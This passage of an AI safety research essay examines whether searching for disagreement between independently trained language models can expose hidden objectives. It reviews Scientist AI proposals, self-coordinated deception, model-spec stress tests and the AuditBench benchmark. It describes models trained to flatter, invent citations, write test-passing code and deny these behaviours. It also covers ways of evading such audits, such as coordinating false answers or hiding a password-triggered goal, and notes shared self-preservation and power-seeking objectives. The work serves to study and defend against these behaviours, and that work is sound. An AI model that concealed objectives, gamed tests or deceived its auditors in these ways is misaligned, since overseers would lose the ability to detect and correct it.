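On Gemma and OLMo, the share of believable dangerous answers is much higher for the NIP version than for the base model, which fits the explanation that fine-tuning had taught the NIP version to write convincing reckless advice. However, Africa and Holmes designed this measure after seeing the results of the search, so it needs confirmation on new models. A second judge agreed with the first on 85% of 240 answers, but it rated more of the base model's answers believable and fewer of the NIP version's, so the true gap may be smaller than the table shows.

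Testing the base model only on prompts found against a fine-tuned version would be too weak a control, because optimized prompts often transfer poorly. The number of prompts also affects the result. When the researchers added a fourth prompt, found against a model they had trained by another method, the base models' highest shares on sports rose from 15.0% to 17.0%, from 4.5% to 7.5% and from 15.5% to 19.5%. The NIP versions' highest shares did not change.

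### Could disagreement expose a hidden objective?

Suppose one of two independently trained networks has learned an objective that its developers didn't intend, and it distorts some of its answers to serve that objective. There is no reason to expect the other network to distort the same answers in the same way. A search for disagreement might then find the distorted answers, even if nobody knows what the objective is.

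The closest published proposals come from work on Scientist AI, a design for an AI that estimates how likely statements are to be true and has no goals. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) want each question to have exactly one valid probability, given the system's data and its prior (the weight it gives each theory before seeing the data). They argue that if several answers were equally valid, a hidden process could choose among them to influence the world. They also suggest asking a second instance of the system whether revealing the first one's answer could cause harm, which checks the consequences of the answer and not whether the two instances agree.

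If each question has one valid answer, every disagreement shows that at least one network is wrong, as when two classifiers label the same image differently. A hidden objective could cause the error, but so could limited training. A search that maximizes the difference between the networks will find the worst errors of either kind, so the auditor still needs control pairs.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* that training rarely produces a dangerous predictor, because serious harm would require many coordinated false safety judgments and nothing in training rewards that coordination. To test this, they suggest training predictors from independent random starting points and using adversarial search to look for dangerous ones among those with similar loss. The search could refute the argument by finding many dangerous predictors,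 but it could not prove the argument by finding none. Their test examines predictors one at a time and needs a definition of harm. Comparing predictors in pairs would not need that definition, but someone would have to work out what each disagreement means.

**Questions without one valid answer.** *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* points out that a conditional probability is undefined when the condition is impossible, so any answer is then valid. Very unlikely conditions cause a similar problem. Suppose two networks both give a condition a probability of one in a billion, but give the condition and the answer together probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8 in a billion. These joint probabilities barely differ, but the conditional probabilities are 20% and 80%. An unrestricted search could drift towards such questions, so it should only consider questions whose conditions are plausible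 according to both networks. The problem is broader for ordinary chatbots, because many of the questions people ask them have several good answers.

**Shared data.** The test works only if one network has the hidden objective and the other does not. Suppose each training run has a 5% chance of producing a hidden objective, independently of the others. If at least one of two networks has such an objective, there is a 97% chance that only one does. Now suppose instead that there is a 4% chance that the shared data gives every network the same hidden objective, and a further 1% chance per run of an independent one. The risk for each network is still about 5%, but if either network has a hidden objective, the chance that only one does falls to 32%. Bengio and colleagues exclude a related case from their safety argument, in which someone engineers the prior or the collection of data so that the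 correct answer itself steers people towards harm. In that case, better training would make the networks agree more closely on the harmful answer.

A search for disagreements misses mistakes that both networks make, and language models often make the same mistakes even when different companies train them. The networks could also share hidden objectives. Bengio and colleagues cite theoretical arguments that self-preservation and power-seeking help achieve almost any goal, so two networks with different final goals might both understate the risk of giving an AI more computing power. The search would then find no disagreement on that question.

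*Self-Coordinated Deception in Current AI Models* considers a researcher who puts the same question to isolated instances of one model, expecting dishonest instances to contradict one another. A model that suspected this test could deliberately pick a false answer that the other instances would also be likely to pick. The study measures whether models can do this, not whether they are inclined to. Two independently trained networks would probably find it harder than two copies of one network, but they might still settle on the most obvious false answer. A gradient search doesn't need a network's cooperation, but it can only follow differences that exist in the outputs.

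Even a clear case of deception by one network would not show that it has an objective of its own. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) argues that the same behaviour can come from an objective supplied by the input, and that no existing experiment rules this out from deceptive behaviour alone. This is a particular concern with optimized inputs. The prompts in Africa and Holmes' experiment asked for bad advice, so the models that gave it may only have been following instructions. Finding the same behaviour on natural inputs without such a request would rule out that explanation, although the objective could still have come from the training data.

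### Disagreement on written scenarios

Disagreement between models can point to real problems when the inputs are ordinary text. The best evidence comes from Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*. A model spec, or specification, describes how a developer wants its models to behave. The researchers used language models to write over 410,000 user requests that force a choice between two values, such as following the user's instructions and giving sound business advice.

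Twelve leading models of the time answered each request. Another model scored every answer from 0 (strongly opposes a value) to 6 (strongly favours it). The researchers calculated the standard deviation of the scores for each of the two values and used the larger one as the measure of disagreement. The threshold for high disagreement was 1.5, which is the standard deviation for two models with scores of 1 and 4.

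The researchers then checked answers from five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published specification. Three language models judged the answers, and an answer failed if most of them rated it non-compliant or ambiguous.

| Scenarios | At least one of five models fails | All five fail |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all twelve models | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the five OpenAI models | 82.1% | 5.1% |

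The rise in the middle column is expected, because five very different answers are more likely to include a bad one. The last column, which shows how often all five answers failed, is more informative because varied answers should also be more likely to include an acceptable one. Zhang and colleagues call this frequent violation, and its rate was nearly five times higher where the OpenAI models disagreed than in random scenarios. In a separate comparison, the rate was 9.7% when disagreement was high and 0.7% when it was low, a difference of more than 13 times. When the researchers read such cases, they found principles in the specification that contradicted each other or allowed several interpretations.

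The size of the effect depends on the judges, who agreed only moderately. If one judge's objection is enough to fail an answer, the share of high-disagreement scenarios on which all five models fail rises from 9.7% to 49.4%. Difficult requests may also cause both disagreement and violations, so disagreement is a useful signal of violations here but may not cause them.

These results support the hidden-objective proposal less than they might seem to. When all five models fail, the fault is probably in the specification they share, but the proposal depends on a fault in one model. The cases in which one model's answer differed sharply from all the others are more relevant. Zhang and colleagues report that these outliers revealed clear misalignment in every model they studied, as well as needless refusals.

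The researchers also chose their scenarios from requests that were already written. This resembles query by committee, an older technique in which several models predict labels for unlabelled examples and people label those on which the models disagree. A gradient search instead changes the input to increase disagreement, and the resulting disagreement may have nothing to do with a flaw in the specification. The increase of 5 to 13 times is therefore weak evidence of what share of optimized inputs would reveal a real problem.

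### White-box tools in auditing benchmarks

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested how much various tools help an AI agent find hidden behaviours. They gave each of 56 copies of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user or inventing citations, and trained the copies not to confess. The agent investigated each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour. With only ordinary chat access, it found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs.

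The best tools used a second language model to write many varied prompts, which raised success to between 51.6% and 58.0%. They needed no access to the internals of the model being tested. The five white-box tools, which read or alter that model's internal activity, helped with only one of the four kinds of training.

| How the model learned the behaviour | How it learned not to confess | Average effect of a white-box tool |
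|---|---|---|
| Documents describing the behaviour | Imitating answers that don't confess | 6.7 points better |
| Documents describing the behaviour | KTO, which also penalizes confessions | 3.5 points worse |
| Example conversations | Imitating answers that don't confess | Within 1 point |
| Example conversations | KTO, which also penalizes confessions | 3.8 points worse |

None of the five tools uses gradients to search for inputs, so the benchmark doesn't measure how well a divergence search would do. But the failures it recorded are relevant to interpreting disagreements. One tool altered the model's internal activity to make it more honest, and success fell to 22.3%. The altered models often produced false confessions of faults, and the agent spent its time investigating how their answers differed from the unaltered ones. A divergence search without controls could mislead an auditor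 in the same way.

In other runs the evidence was sound, but the agent didn't work out what it meant. One model had learned to write code that passes only the given tests. A tool returned internal features related to the input and output formats of programming contests, yet the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. An unreadable prompt on which two models disagree could be even harder to turn into the right hypothesis.

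These averages don't capture one argument for white-box tools. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, argues that a model that always denies a secret goal may leave no evidence of it in its outputs. Its example is a model that uses the word "incidentally" in every answer about physics and convincingly denies having this goal unless it receives a password. Asking the model about its goals would reveal nothing, but comparing its physics answers with the original model's would expose the habit without a gradient search or the password.
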